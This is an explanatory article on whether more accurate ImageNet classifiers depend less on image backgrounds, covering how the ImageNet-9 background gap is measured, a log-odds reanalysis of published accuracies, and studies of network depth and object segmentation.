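# Do more accurate ImageNet classifiers rely less on image backgrounds?

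## What the background gap is and how it is measured

An image classifier is a program that names what a photograph shows. Computer vision researchers mostly train and compare classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that people have labelled with the name of one object each. What surrounds the object can also change a classifier's answer. For example, a classifier may recognise a car on a road but fail when the car is cut out and placed on clouds (Li, 2026, *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*).

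*Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) introduced the background gap to measure how much a classifier relies on image backgrounds. The gap is roughly the accuracy, in percentage points, that a classifier loses when the backgrounds of its test images no longer match the objects in front of them. More accurate classifiers usually have a smaller gap. The reason for this is harder to determine and depends a good deal on how the researchers made the test images.

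### ImageNet and the classifiers trained on it

The standard version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training images. The classes are narrow. The list on Hugging Face's *imagenet 1k* page begins with tench, goldfish and great white shark, and well over a hundred classes are kinds of dog. In supervised training, a network receives labelled photographs and outputs a probability for each class. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the labelled class. Nothing in this procedure specifies which part of the picture the network should use as evidence.

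ImageNet accuracy is the share of validation images, which the network has not trained on, that the network classifies correctly with its first guess. From 2012 onwards, the yearly ImageNet competition used a more lenient measure that allowed five guesses per image. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) explains that one reason for this leniency is that an image may contain several objects but has only one label. Work on backgrounds generally reports the stricter first-guess accuracy.

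The classifiers come in families that share a design: AlexNet (2012), VGG (2014), ResNet (2016), EfficientNet (2019) and ConvNeXt (2022). Accuracy rises in roughly that order. *MAPS* (2026), a study of vision models on synthetic 3D scenes, lists accuracies of 56.5% for AlexNet and between 82.5% and 84.1% for three sizes of ConvNeXt. VGG falls between AlexNet and the widely used ResNet-50, which scores 77.6% in Xiao and colleagues' table. The smallest EfficientNet scores 77.2% there, slightly below ResNet-50, but larger EfficientNets score well above both. Networks in the same family can also differ in their training data. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022), which introduced ConvNeXt, some networks were trained only on ImageNet, while others were first trained on a larger set of about 14 million images in 21,841 classes.

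### Why a classifier would use the background

Most photographs of live fish have water in them, so a patch of murky green is some evidence for "fish" even if the fish is hard to make out. Xiao and colleagues checked how much evidence of this sort ImageNet backgrounds contain by training classifiers on images with the objects removed. Those classifiers correctly classified around 40–50% of ordinary photographs in a nine-class test, where guessing would get 11%.

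Training for accuracy rewards a network for learning which backgrounds go with which labels. Using any correlation that holds in both the training and test photographs raises the score, whether or not a person would consider it a proper reason for the answer. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) treats backgrounds as a common example of such an unintended cue.

A small calculation shows why ignoring the background would be a mistake for a classifier that meets only ordinary photographs. Suppose that dogs and fish are equally common, and that the object and the background give independent evidence. The odds then multiply:

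odds of dog against fish = odds from the object × odds from the background

Suppose a blurred shape in a photograph favours dog over fish by 3 to 1, and the water behind it favours fish over dog by 30 to 1. Together they give odds of 10 to 1 for fish, so fish is the best answer, and on ordinary photographs it will be right ten times in eleven. If someone pastes blurred dogs onto water, the same rule will be wrong nearly every time. If the picture of the dog is sharp enough to favour dog by 1,000 to 1, the best answer is dog, at about 33 to 1, although the water counts for as much in the calculation as before.

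People use context too, and Xiao and colleagues do not argue that using backgrounds is always a fault. It becomes a problem when a classifier mislabels a clearly visible object because of its background.

### How ImageNet-9 was made

Xiao and colleagues built a test set called ImageNet-9 to separate the two kinds of evidence. They posted their paper in June 2020 and published it in 2021 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. The test set is still in use, and Wang and Lu (2026) include it among the benchmarks in *Inference Dynamics*, their study of how visual cues spread through a network.

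ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy, so that "goldfish" sits under "fish". The construction uses this hierarchy to group ImageNet classes that share an ancestor. The nine broad classes are dog (116 ImageNet classes), bird (52), vehicle (42), reptile (36), carnivore (35, excluding dogs), insect (27), instrument (26), primate (20) and fish (16). Together they cover 370 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The classes had to be broad because cutting out an object requires a bounding box, a rectangle drawn around it by an annotator, and too few ImageNet pictures have one to fill the narrow classes.

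Several filters then removed pictures:

- Each image had to have exactly one bounding box, and the cropping that classifiers apply to their input had to leave at least half of that box in view.
- For background-only versions, the box could not cover more than 90% of the image.
- For cut-outs, an algorithm called GrabCut had to succeed. GrabCut starts from the box, estimates which colours belong to the object and which to its surroundings, and looks for the best boundary between them, repeating until the outline settles.

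GrabCut makes mistakes, so the team also checked the test images by hand. They removed cut-outs that missed the object or included much of the old background. They also removed background images that still showed a member of the class, which happens when a photograph has two dogs and an annotator boxed only one. After balancing the classes, they had 450 test images per class, 4,050 in all.

The surviving pictures each show a single object that does not fill the frame and stands out well enough for an algorithm to trace, so they are not a representative sample of ImageNet. Cluttered scenes, where context might matter more, were less likely to be included.

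### One photograph, six versions

Xiao and colleagues illustrate the versions with a photograph of an insect. The six that matter most are these.

| Version | The object | The background |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The insect | Its own, unaltered |
| Only-FG | The insect, cut out | Black |
| Only-BG-T | None | Its own, with a strip of it tiled over the insect's box |
| Mixed-Same | The insect, cut out | From another insect photograph |
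| Mixed-Rand | The insect, cut out | From a photograph of a random class |
| Mixed-Next | The insect, cut out | From the next class on the list, here instrument |

A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classified this picture correctly in its original form and in the Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand versions, but got the Mixed-Next version wrong. It also answered "insect" when shown only the background, but failed when shown only the insect (Only-FG).

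A classifier that fails when an object is placed on black may not have been relying on the original background. ImageNet photographs rarely have black backgrounds, so the unfamiliar background may cause the error. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) places cut-out objects on black, white and random noise, so its test doesn't depend on a single unusual background.

The mixed versions take their new backgrounds from Only-BG-T, where the team covered each object by tiling its bounding box with the largest rectangular strip of the picture outside the box. They did not use neural networks that fill holes with plausible content, because such a network might have learned to fill a hole in a flower with an insect. A composite, meaning a test image with an object from one photograph on the background of another, therefore has a cut edge around the object and often some repeated texture behind it.

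Background-only accuracy is accuracy on images such as Only-BG-T, where only the background is left. It measures whether a classifier can identify the class from the background, which does not imply that the background influences the classifier when the object is also present. Background-only accuracy also partly reflects the object, because the size of the tiled patch gives some information about the size of the missing object. A classifier trained only on objects against a black background still reached about 23% on background-only images, roughly twice the rate of guessing.

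### Scoring 1,000 classes on nine

A classifier trained on ImageNet chooses among 1,000 narrow classes, but ImageNet-9 has nine broad ones, so each prediction has to be mapped to a broad class. *An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders* (2024) gives the example of toucans and flamingos, which both count as birds, so a classifier that mistakes one for the other is still marked correct. This is a large part of why ResNet-50 scores 96.2% on the Original version of ImageNet-9 but 77.6% on ImageNet.

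There are two obvious ways to translate the classifier's output into a broad class. One is to take the most probable class and look up which broad class, if any, it belongs to. The other is to add up the probabilities within each broad class and choose the largest total. Li uses sums for a similar test with eight kinds of object. Xiao and colleagues do not state their rule in the paper.

The choice of scoring rule can change the answer. For example, a classifier might give a photo of a bee on a flower 30% for daisy, 25% for bee and 20% for fly, with the rest scattered over other classes. Under lookup, the answer is daisy, which is outside the nine classes and counts as wrong. Under summing, the answer is insect, with at least 45%. Lookup can also push background-only accuracy below 11%, because a classifier may predict one of the 630 classes that belong to none of the nine. Gaps are therefore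 strictly comparable within one paper, but not between papers that use different scoring rules.

### The background gap and the total loss

With the versions in hand, the definition is short:

background gap = accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand

If a classifier gets 80% of the Mixed-Same images right and 72% of the Mixed-Rand images, its background gap is 8 percentage points. The background matches the correct class in Mixed-Same but carries no information about the class in Mixed-Rand, so about one Mixed-Rand image in nine gets a matching background by chance. The gap therefore slightly understates how much accuracy drops when the background doesn't match. If accuracy is *s* with matching backgrounds and *d* with mismatched ones, accuracy on Mixed-Rand is *s*/9 + 8*d*/9. The gap is then eight ninths of *s* − *d*, so a gap of 8 points corresponds to a true difference of 9.

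The background gap is accuracy on Mixed-Same minus accuracy on Mixed-Rand. Original, the set of unaltered photographs, is a less suitable baseline because Mixed-Rand images differ from it in more than their mismatched backgrounds. They also have rough edges where GrabCut cut out the object, and scraps of the old background that came with it. Any of these changes could cause a classifier to make mistakes. Mixed-Same images are cut and pasted in the same way, so the subtraction largely cancels the effects of the edges and scraps. Li instead pastes each object back onto its own background and excludes classifiers whose number of correct answers changes noticeably.

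The other subtraction has its uses, and some papers report only that one. It is the total loss:

total loss = accuracy on unaltered images − accuracy on composites with changed backgrounds

The total loss in accuracy from Original to Mixed-Rand is the background gap plus the loss from Original to Mixed-Same. For ResNet-50, the background gap is 6.0 points and the total loss is 19.9. The total loss overstates the effect of a misleading background because it also includes the accuracy lost to cutting and pasting the images.

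However, the background gap can miss some reliance on backgrounds because the nine classes are broad. A toucan on a flamingo's lagoon counts as Mixed-Same, because both are birds. If a classifier relies on rainforest to recognise toucans, it may already fail on that image. The failure lowers Mixed-Same accuracy, which is the baseline for the gap, so the gap does not count it. The part of the total loss that the gap leaves out therefore probably includes some real reliance on backgrounds as well as the effects of pasting, and ImageNet-9 alone cannot separate the two.

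A background gap that shrinks as ImageNet accuracy rises has three possible interpretations. Better classifiers may rely less on backgrounds because they recognise the object better. Or the smaller gap may only reflect higher accuracy, since a classifier that makes fewer mistakes of every kind will also make fewer on images with mismatched backgrounds, even if it relies on backgrounds as much as before. Or classifiers may keep relying on backgrounds, in which case the gap will level off above zero however accurate they become.

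## The view that better classifiers depend less on backgrounds

The evidence for this view comes mainly from 2020, when Xiao and colleagues tested popular networks of the time on ImageNet-9 and concluded in their abstract that "more accurate models tend to depend on backgrounds less". The designers of those networks were aiming for accuracy and speed, so if the conclusion is right, years of work on ImageNet accuracy also reduced reliance on backgrounds as a side effect.

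### Ten networks on ImageNet-9

Xiao and colleagues compared two groups of five networks. The first group had already been trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The researchers trained the second group directly on the nine broad classes, using the IN-9L dataset. IN-9L includes ImageNet pictures of those classes whether or not they have a bounding box, so it is about four times the size of ImageNet-9's training set.

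| Network | Training set | ImageNet accuracy | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-v3 | ImageNet | 67.9% | 91.0% | 69.7% | 56.1% | 13.6 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | ImageNet | 77.2% | 95.6% | 79.7% | 67.8% | 11.9 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 77.6% | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 |
| WRN-50x2 | ImageNet | 78.5% | 95.8% | 81.7% | 73.0% | 8.7 |
| DPN-92 | ImageNet | 80.0% | 96.8% | 85.4% | 77.6% | 7.8 |
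| AlexNet | IN-9L | – | 86.7% | 76.2% | 54.2% | 22.0 |
| ShuffleNet | IN-9L | – | 95.7% | 86.7% | 69.4% | 17.3 |
| ResNet-50 | IN-9L | – | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 |
| WRN-50x2 | IN-9L | – | 97.2% | 90.6% | 78.0% | 12.6 |
| VGG16-BN | IN-9L | – | 97.6% | 91.0% | 78.0% | 13.0 |

MobileNet-v3 and ShuffleNet are small networks meant for phones. WRN-50x2 is a ResNet-50 with wider layers, DPN-92 combines two ways of connecting layers, and VGG16-BN is a 16-layer VGG.

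In both groups, the least accurate network has the largest gap. Among the ImageNet-trained networks, the gap falls from 13.6 points for MobileNet-v3 to 7.8 for DPN-92. Among those trained on IN-9L, it falls from 22.0 for AlexNet to 13.0 for VGG16-BN. The groups differ in training images, number of classes and most of their architectures, so the decline doesn't seem specific to one training set.

The gap shrinks here because accuracy rises more on Mixed-Rand than on Mixed-Same, not because the networks get worse at images with matching backgrounds. Between MobileNet-v3 and DPN-92, Mixed-Same accuracy rises by 15.7 points and Mixed-Rand accuracy by 21.5. Between AlexNet and VGG16-BN, the rises are 14.8 and 23.8 points.

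The rise in Mixed-Rand accuracy is the best evidence for the view. Because the backgrounds are random, a network can score higher only by recognising the object more often or by letting the background interfere less. If progress on ImageNet had come mostly from learning more background cues, Mixed-Rand accuracy would have stalled while Mixed-Same accuracy rose, and the gap would have widened. Better handling of the rough edges around cut-out objects could explain part of the rise, but it should raise Mixed-Same accuracy as well.

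The decline also appears when the accuracy gap is measured as a share of correct answers. DPN-92 is more accurate than MobileNet-v3 on Mixed-Same, and its accuracy falls by a smaller proportion on Mixed-Rand, 9% compared with 20%. The decline is less clear on a log-odds scale, which also takes errors into account.

### Lines that converge

Xiao and colleagues also plotted accuracy on each version of ImageNet-9 against ImageNet accuracy and fitted a line to each. All the lines slope upwards. Those for Mixed-Same, Mixed-Rand and Mixed-Next get closer together as ImageNet accuracy rises, and the team interpreted this convergence as growing robustness to misleading backgrounds.

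Backgrounds are helpful in Mixed-Same, uninformative in Mixed-Rand and misleading in Mixed-Next. The ResNet-50 trained on IN-9L scores 89.9%, 75.6% and 71.2% on the three versions. If networks ignored backgrounds, all three scores would be about the same, so on this view we should expect the lines for the three versions to converge as ImageNet accuracy rises. The three gaps between the lines provide only two separate findings, because the gap between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Next is the sum of the other two.

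The table has enough data to roughly reproduce the chart. In a least-squares fit to the five ImageNet-trained networks, Mixed-Same accuracy rises by about 1.2 points and Mixed-Rand accuracy by about 1.7 for each extra point of ImageNet accuracy, so the gap between them shrinks by about half a point.

Background-only accuracy rises too, by about 0.3 points for each point of ImageNet accuracy. MobileNet-v3 recognises the class from the background alone in 15.7% of Only-BG-T images, and DPN-92 in 20.6%. EfficientNet-b0 has the lowest score, 11.9%. More accurate networks thus seem to get somewhat more information from backgrounds, which fits poorly with a literal reading of the sentence in the abstract. Xiao and colleagues are more careful in the introduction, where they write that more accurate models exploit background correlations more and are also more robust to changes of background.

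Both can be true at once. Take the dog pasted onto water again, this time with two networks:

- For a weaker network, the object favours dog by 5 to 1 and the water favours fish by 10 to 1. Fish wins by 2 to 1, and the answer is wrong.
- For a stronger network, the object favours dog by 200 to 1 and the water favours fish by 20 to 1. Dog wins by 10 to 1, and the answer is right.

The stronger network gets more evidence from the water than the weaker one, but it gets so much more from the dog that the water no longer changes the answer. It therefore depends less on backgrounds in the sense that fewer of its answers change when the background does, but not in the sense that the background has less weight in the calculation. The background gap counts answers, so the 2020 results support the claim about answers much better than the claim about weight.

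### How much five networks can support

The gap doesn't fall steadily as accuracy rises. ResNet-50 has the smallest gap in the ImageNet-trained group, 6.0 points, although WRN-50x2 and DPN-92 are both more accurate. Among the top three networks, the gap if anything grows with accuracy.

The fitted slope depends heavily on MobileNet-v3, whose ImageNet accuracy is more than nine points below that of the next network. The other four lie within three points of one another. Across all five, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and the gap is −0.76, but five networks with no true relationship between the two would produce a correlation at least that far from zero about one time in seven. Without MobileNet-v3, the correlation weakens to −0.34.

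The evidence for this view is stronger in the IN-9L group, where the correlation between the gap and accuracy on Original is −0.94, or −0.91 without AlexNet. As accuracy rises, the gap grows only once, by 0.4 points from WRN-50x2 to VGG16-BN. That difference means little because each accuracy comes from only 4,050 images. If the Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand results were independent, sampling error would give each gap a margin of nearly two points either way. The true margin is probably narrower because the same objects appear in both versions.

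However, chance in the choice of images can't easily explain the difference between EfficientNet-b0 and ResNet-50. Their gaps differ by 5.9 points, although their ImageNet accuracies differ by only 0.4. Something other than accuracy must affect the gap, perhaps the architecture, the training recipe or luck in a single training run.

The two ResNet-50s present the same problem. They score almost identically on Original, 96.2% for the one trained on ImageNet and 96.3% for the one trained on IN-9L, but their gaps are 6.0 and 14.3 points. The ImageNet network is hardly any better on Mixed-Rand. Nearly all of the difference comes from Mixed-Same, where the backgrounds match and the IN-9L network scores 7.6 points higher. Xiao and colleagues looked into whether finer classes or larger training sets explained the smaller gap of ImageNet-trained networks, found that neither did, and left the question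 open.

The 2020 results are therefore fair evidence that weak networks have larger gaps than strong ones, but poor evidence about differences among the strong ones. A straight line also can't show whether the gap eventually disappears or levels off. The line fitted to the five ImageNet-trained networks reaches zero at an ImageNet accuracy of about 96% and then turns negative, which would mean that mismatched backgrounds helped.

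These networks are now outdated, and newer tests cover stronger models. In *ImageNet-BG*, Piekarek and Szyc (2025) placed cut-out objects on new backgrounds to test designs up to vision transformers. Li (2026) scored 40 classifiers with ImageNet accuracies of up to 88.9%.

### Depth as a way to separate object from background

The view would be more convincing if there were a reason for a network trained only to name objects to learn to discount their backgrounds. One possible explanation is depth, the number of layers in the network. Early layers respond to small local patterns such as edges and patches of texture, and an edge on a guitar looks much like an edge on the sofa behind it. Later layers combine these responses over larger areas. With enough layers, a network might learn to strengthen the responses that together make up the guitar and suppress the rest. It would then be separating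 the object from the scene, which vision researchers call segmentation, without having been given object outlines to learn from.

Seijdel, Tsakmakidis and colleagues (2020) tested this idea in *Depth in convolutional neural networks solves scene segmentation*, a month after *Noise or Signal* appeared. They used ResNets with 6, 10, 18, 34, 50, 101 and 152 layers, because adding layers to a ResNet can leave its other components much the same.

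The team cut out objects from 27 ImageNet classes, including acoustic guitar, canoe, dishwasher and park bench, and placed them on three kinds of background:

- plain white (270 images)
- a congruent scene, of a type where the object often appears (810 images)
- an incongruent scene, which the team picked by hand as atypical (810 images)

The scenes came from a separate photograph collection, and each network had to put the correct one of 1,000 classes among its top five guesses. Forty people took a version of the test. They saw each picture for 32 milliseconds, followed by a scrambled image, and then chose from the 27 names.

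People did best on white backgrounds, worse on congruent scenes and worst on incongruent ones. All the networks also did better with congruent scenes than with incongruent ones, but the difference was smaller in deeper networks. The six-layer network did better with congruent scenes than with white backgrounds, so the scene evidently helped it. Whether the background was congruent, incongruent or absent mattered much less for the deepest networks.

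To compare the shallowest and deepest networks, Seijdel and colleagues scored each network on 38 subsets of the images and measured how much accuracy it lost on incongruent scenes. A rank test on the losses of ResNet-6 and ResNet-152 gave a U statistic of 1,420 out of a possible 1,444. This means that if you pick a subset at random for each network, ResNet-6 has the larger loss about 98% of the time. The p-value is below 0.001, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the subsets overlap and the test involves only one copy of each network. The test can't show how much another six-layer network would differ. The two networks also differ in more than depth, since ResNet-6 lacks the shortcut connections that define a ResNet, and the team trained it themselves but downloaded the others.

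In two further tests, the team added visual noise to either the object or the background. Noise on the object alone reduced accuracy modestly on congruent scenes and severely on incongruent ones. Noise on the background alone improved accuracy on incongruent scenes. Both results are consistent with a network that combines evidence from the object and the scene.

The team then slid a grey square across each picture and recorded how far the network's score for the correct class fell when the square covered the object or the background. Covering the background lowered the score less in deeper networks, as the segmentation idea predicts. But on white backgrounds and congruent scenes, covering the object also lowered it less. Part of the improvement may therefore be a general ability to classify images with parts hidden. The test also used only the images that each network had classified correctly,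 so each network was tested on a different set.

If deep networks learn to segment images, segmenting the images beforehand should help them less. The most direct evidence comes from Seijdel and colleagues, who trained ResNets with 6, 10, 18 and 34 layers on about 9,000 pictures of birds, elephants, horses and zebras, using either whole photographs or cut-outs of the animals. They trained each network ten times on each type of image, with different starting weights. Every network did better with cut-outs during the first ten passes through the data. After that, the deeper networks trained on whole photographs caught up, while the six-layer network kept doing better with cut-outs throughout training. The six-layer network also approached its final accuracy sooner with cut-outs, and did so in all ten cut-out runs sooner than in any of the ten whole-photograph runs. ResNet-10 showed a weaker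 version of the same effect.

This result is more reliable than the comparison on pasted objects because the runs were repeated, but it covers only ten animal classes, far fewer than ImageNet's thousand. Neither experiment separates the effect of depth from that of accuracy, because deeper ResNets are generally also more accurate.

### Later tests of the idea

Some of the same researchers later studied individual network layers in *Human visual cortex and deep convolutional neural network care deeply about object background* (Loke, Seijdel and colleagues, 2023). They trained and compared five copies each of AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. They showed the networks 120 objects from five categories, each on plain grey and on three scrambled backgrounds of increasing contrast. For every layer, they tested whether pictures with the same kind of background or pictures with the same kind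 of object produced more similar patterns of activity.

In early layers, pictures with similar backgrounds produced similar activity. Pictures of the same object category began to produce similar activity in later layers, and this effect was stronger in the deeper networks. In AlexNet, the shallowest of the four, the output layer still grouped pictures mainly by background. This matches the 2020 account well, and AlexNet also has the largest gap of the ten networks on ImageNet-9.

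In untrained networks, which serve as a control, every layer separated pictures with a background from pictures without one, and no layer grouped them by category. A network therefore has to learn to remove the background, because depth alone doesn't do it.

What a network learns may depend on the task. Loke and colleagues chose scrambled backgrounds that gave no clue to the object, and they fine-tuned the networks on photographs of the five categories before the test. They point out that when the background does predict the category, as a park predicts a frisbee, a network may not need to separate the object from the background. Backgrounds in ImageNet photographs often do predict the category.

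More recent work extends the question to vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information across them. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from a network's internal activity whether two patches belonged to the same object. Always answering "different" would be right for 72.6% of pairs. The probe reached 84.2% with a large transformer trained on ImageNet labels, even though those labels give only an object's name, not its outline.

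The same probe reached only 76.3% with MAE, a transformer of the same size trained to fill in hidden parts of images. It reached 90.2% with DINOv2-Large, which was trained to produce consistent descriptions of different views of an image. Li and colleagues did not vary depth or swap backgrounds, so their result supports only one part of the proposed mechanism, that networks can learn which parts of a picture belong together without being trained in segmentation. How well they learn this depends on the training task as well as the number of layers.

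Depth also predicts the gaps on ImageNet-9 poorly. Among the networks that Xiao and colleagues trained on IN-9L, VGG16-BN has 16 layers and a gap of 13.0 points, while ResNet-50 has about three times as many layers and a gap of 14.3. WRN-50x2 is as deep as ResNet-50 but wider, and its gap is smaller than ResNet-50's after training on IN-9L but larger after training on ImageNet.

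## The view that the smaller gap only reflects higher accuracy

The second interpretation of the trend is that more accurate classifiers rely on backgrounds as much as less accurate ones do. A mismatched background turns a right answer into a wrong one only when the evidence from the object is already weak. The gap in percentage points is smaller for accurate classifiers only because they have fewer such images.

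The objects in three photographs might favour the correct class by 2 to 1, 10 to 1 and 100 to 1. If each object is pasted onto a background that favours a wrong class by 5 to 1, the classifier gets the first one wrong and the other two right. A better classifier that finds four times as much evidence in every object would have odds of 8, 40 and 400 to 1, and would get all three right. The background would still favour the wrong class by 5 to 1, but it would change none of the answers instead of one.

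A classifier that scores 99% on Mixed-Same could in principle score zero on Mixed-Rand, a gap of 99 points, so high accuracy alone does not guarantee a small gap. The argument also depends on the assumption that a mismatched background has a limited and fairly constant effect, changing the classifier's answer only in borderline cases.

### A fixed penalty in log-odds

To test the argument, we need a scale on which a constant pull gives a constant gap. The usual choice is log-odds:

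log-odds = ln(accuracy / error rate)

AlexNet, trained on IN-9L, gets 3.20 images right for each one it gets wrong on Mixed-Same, but only 1.18 on Mixed-Rand. Its odds of a right answer fall by a factor of 2.7, so its background gap in log-odds is the natural logarithm of 2.7, or about 1.00.

Xiao and colleagues reported accuracies and gaps in points, not log-odds, so the table below is a recalculation from their accuracies. The fifth column gives the gap in points that each network would have if a mismatched background lowered its log-odds of being correct by the median drop for its group, which is 1.05 for the networks trained on IN-9L and 0.52 for those trained on ImageNet.

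| Network | Training set | Errors on Mixed-Rand per error on Mixed-Same | Gap in log-odds | Gap in points under a fixed penalty | Actual gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | IN-9L | 1.9 | 1.00 | 23.4 | 22.0 |
| ShuffleNet | IN-9L | 2.3 | 1.06 | 17.2 | 17.3 |
| ResNet-50 | IN-9L | 2.4 | 1.06 | 14.2 | 14.3 |
| WRN-50x2 | IN-9L | 2.3 | 1.00 | 13.5 | 12.6 |
| VGG16-BN | IN-9L | 2.4 | 1.05 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
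| MobileNet-v3 | ImageNet | 1.4 | 0.59 | 11.9 | 13.6 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | ImageNet | 1.6 | 0.62 | 9.7 | 11.9 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 1.3 | 0.37 | 8.9 | 6.0 |
| WRN-50x2 | ImageNet | 1.5 | 0.50 | 9.1 | 8.7 |
| DPN-92 | ImageNet | 1.5 | 0.52 | 7.7 | 7.8 |

In the IN-9L group, the gap falls from 22.0 to 13.0 percentage points, but it hardly changes in log-odds. Applying a fixed penalty of 1.05 to each network's Mixed-Same accuracy reproduces all five gaps to within 1.5 points. If anything, the fixed penalty predicts a slightly steeper fall than the actual one. This group gave the clearest evidence that better networks depend less on backgrounds, but its results fit equally well with the view that the smaller gap only reflects higher accuracy.

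Because of the shape of the log-odds curve, the same penalty in log-odds produces a smaller gap as accuracy rises above 50%. At an accuracy of *p*, a small drop in log-odds lowers accuracy by about *p*(1 − *p*) times as much. That factor is 0.25 at an accuracy of 50%, 0.09 at 90% and 0.03 at 97%, so the gap starts to shrink long before a classifier gets close to a perfect score. With the same penalty of 1.05, a network that scored 97% on Mixed-Same would have a gap of about 5 points, and one that scored 99% would have a gap of about 2. Both would look like large improvements on AlexNet's 22 points, even though the penalty had not changed.

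The more accurate networks look more reliant on backgrounds when errors are compared. AlexNet makes 1.9 errors on Mixed-Rand for each error on Mixed-Same, and VGG16-BN makes 2.4. VGG16-BN makes fewer errors in total, but mismatched backgrounds account for a larger share of them, since 59% of its Mixed-Rand errors are beyond what it would make at its Mixed-Same error rate, compared with 48% of AlexNet's.

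### What five networks at a time can show

A fixed log-odds penalty fits the networks trained on ImageNet less closely. Their gaps range from 0.37 to 0.62 in log-odds, and a fixed penalty mispredicts ResNet-50's gap by almost three points. It still accounts for much of the trend. The gap falls by 5.8 points from MobileNet-v3 to DPN-92, and a fixed penalty alone would make it fall by 4.2. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and the gap weakens from −0.76 in points to −0.37 in log-odds. With five networks and no true relationship, a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.37 would occur about half the time.

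The near-perfect agreement in the IN-9L group must be partly luck. If the Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand results are independent, each gap in log-odds has a margin of error of about ±0.1, yet the five gaps differ by only 0.06. The true penalty for VGG16-BN could be anywhere from about a tenth lower to about a fifth higher than for AlexNet. Without AlexNet, the comparison would also cover only a narrow range of accuracy, because the other four networks score between 86.7% and 91.0% on Mixed-Same.

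Higher accuracy can't explain the difference between the networks trained on IN-9L and those trained on ImageNet. The ResNet-50 trained on IN-9L is more accurate on Mixed-Same than the one trained on ImageNet, so if both had the same penalty in log-odds, it should have the smaller gap in points. Instead, its gap is more than twice as large in points and almost three times as large in log-odds (1.06 against 0.37). Part of this difference may come from the scoring. A network trained on ImageNet can name something outside the nine classes, and if such errors are about equally common on both versions of the images, they make its gap look smaller on either scale. Still, the comparison shows that using log-odds doesn't remove every difference between gaps.

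### No scale is neutral

Whether a constant gap in log-odds means constant reliance depends on how backgrounds act on a classifier's answers. Suppose that each image has a margin, which is the evidence for the correct class minus the evidence for its strongest rival, on a log scale. The answer is right when the margin is above zero. Suppose also that a mismatched background takes the same amount *b* off every margin. If the margins follow a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavy tails, and have a spread of *s*, then:

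gap in log-odds = *b* / *s*

Under these assumptions, a better classifier with higher margins keeps the same gap in log-odds as long as *b* and *s* stay the same. But the gap would also stay the same if the classifier gave the background twice as much weight and its margins were twice as spread out. A constant gap in log-odds therefore doesn't show whether the classifier gives the background more weight, less weight or the same weight as before.

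The result also depends on the assumed shape of the curve. If the margins follow a normal distribution instead, the right scale is the probit, which converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, about 84% becomes 1 and about 98% becomes 2. The two curves look almost the same, but on the probit scale the five IN-9L gaps decline slightly (0.61, 0.61, 0.58, 0.54 and 0.57). The data from five networks give no reason to prefer either curve.

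The best scale depends on the question:

- Points suit someone who wants to know how many extra mistakes to expect. If a tenth of the pictures a system meets have mismatched backgrounds, a gap of 20 points costs two extra errors per hundred pictures, and a gap of 5 points costs half an error.
- Error ratios suit someone who wants to know what to fix next, because they show how much of the remaining failure goes with the background.
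- Log-odds and probits suit a comparison of classifiers with very different accuracies, when the aim is to find out whether something other than accuracy has changed.

Ratios can also mislead. VGG16-BN loses 14% of its correct answers between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand, and AlexNet loses 29%, so the better network is half as sensitive by that measure. It is more sensitive by the ratio of error rates, which comes from the same four accuracies. The ratio of error rates also has a maximum, which is lower for weaker classifiers. AlexNet already gets 23.8% of Mixed-Same images wrong, so its error rate could rise by a factor of at most 4.2, whereas VGG16-BN's could rise by a factor of 11.

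So the first two views disagree more about what "reliance" means than about the data. Backgrounds change fewer of the more accurate networks' answers because higher accuracy leaves less room for a gap, but the 2020 figures give little reason to think that these networks give the background less weight.

### Dividing by the largest possible gap

Another way to allow for accuracy is to divide a gap by the largest possible gap. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) did this in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds, Backgrounds*, with a measure they call relative foreground sensitivity (RFS). They added random noise to either the object or the background, rather than swapping backgrounds, and compared the resulting drops in accuracy.

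For this they built RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, such as truck, deer and frog, with a hand-drawn outline of every object. They kept each network's weights frozen and trained only a new final layer to sort its output into the ten classes. Each of about 5,000 test images then received noise at seven strengths, ten times over, in the object and separately in the background. If *m* is the average of the two resulting accuracies, then:

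RFS = (accuracy with noisy backgrounds − accuracy with noisy objects) / (2 × the smaller of *m* and 1 − *m*)

Suppose a network scores 90% with noisy backgrounds and 70% with noisy objects. The average is 80%, and the widest possible gap with that average is 40 points, between 100% and 60%. The actual gap is 20 points, half the maximum, so RFS is 0.5. A second network scores 96% and 88%. Its gap is 8 points, but the widest possible gap with its average of 92% is 16, so its RFS is also 0.5. RFS runs from −1, where only noise in the background lowers accuracy, to 1, where only noise in the object does.

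This normalisation is less neutral than it looks, because when the average accuracy is above 50%, the formula reduces to the difference between the two error rates divided by their sum, which is the error ratio in another form. Dividing the Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand error rates this way gives 0.32 for AlexNet and 0.42 for VGG16-BN, so the normalised gap rises with accuracy, as the error ratio does.

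Moayeri and colleagues tested four ResNets trained on ImageNet with standard supervised learning, with 18, 50, 101 and 152 layers. Accuracy on clean RIVAL10 images rose from 95.5% for the smallest to 99.4% for the largest. Larger networks also did better on noisy images, whichever part of the image the noise covered, although size helped transformers more than ResNets. Moayeri and colleagues plotted the ResNets separately but reported no trend in RFS with size, so their results don't show that larger ResNets are more sensitive to the object relative to the background.

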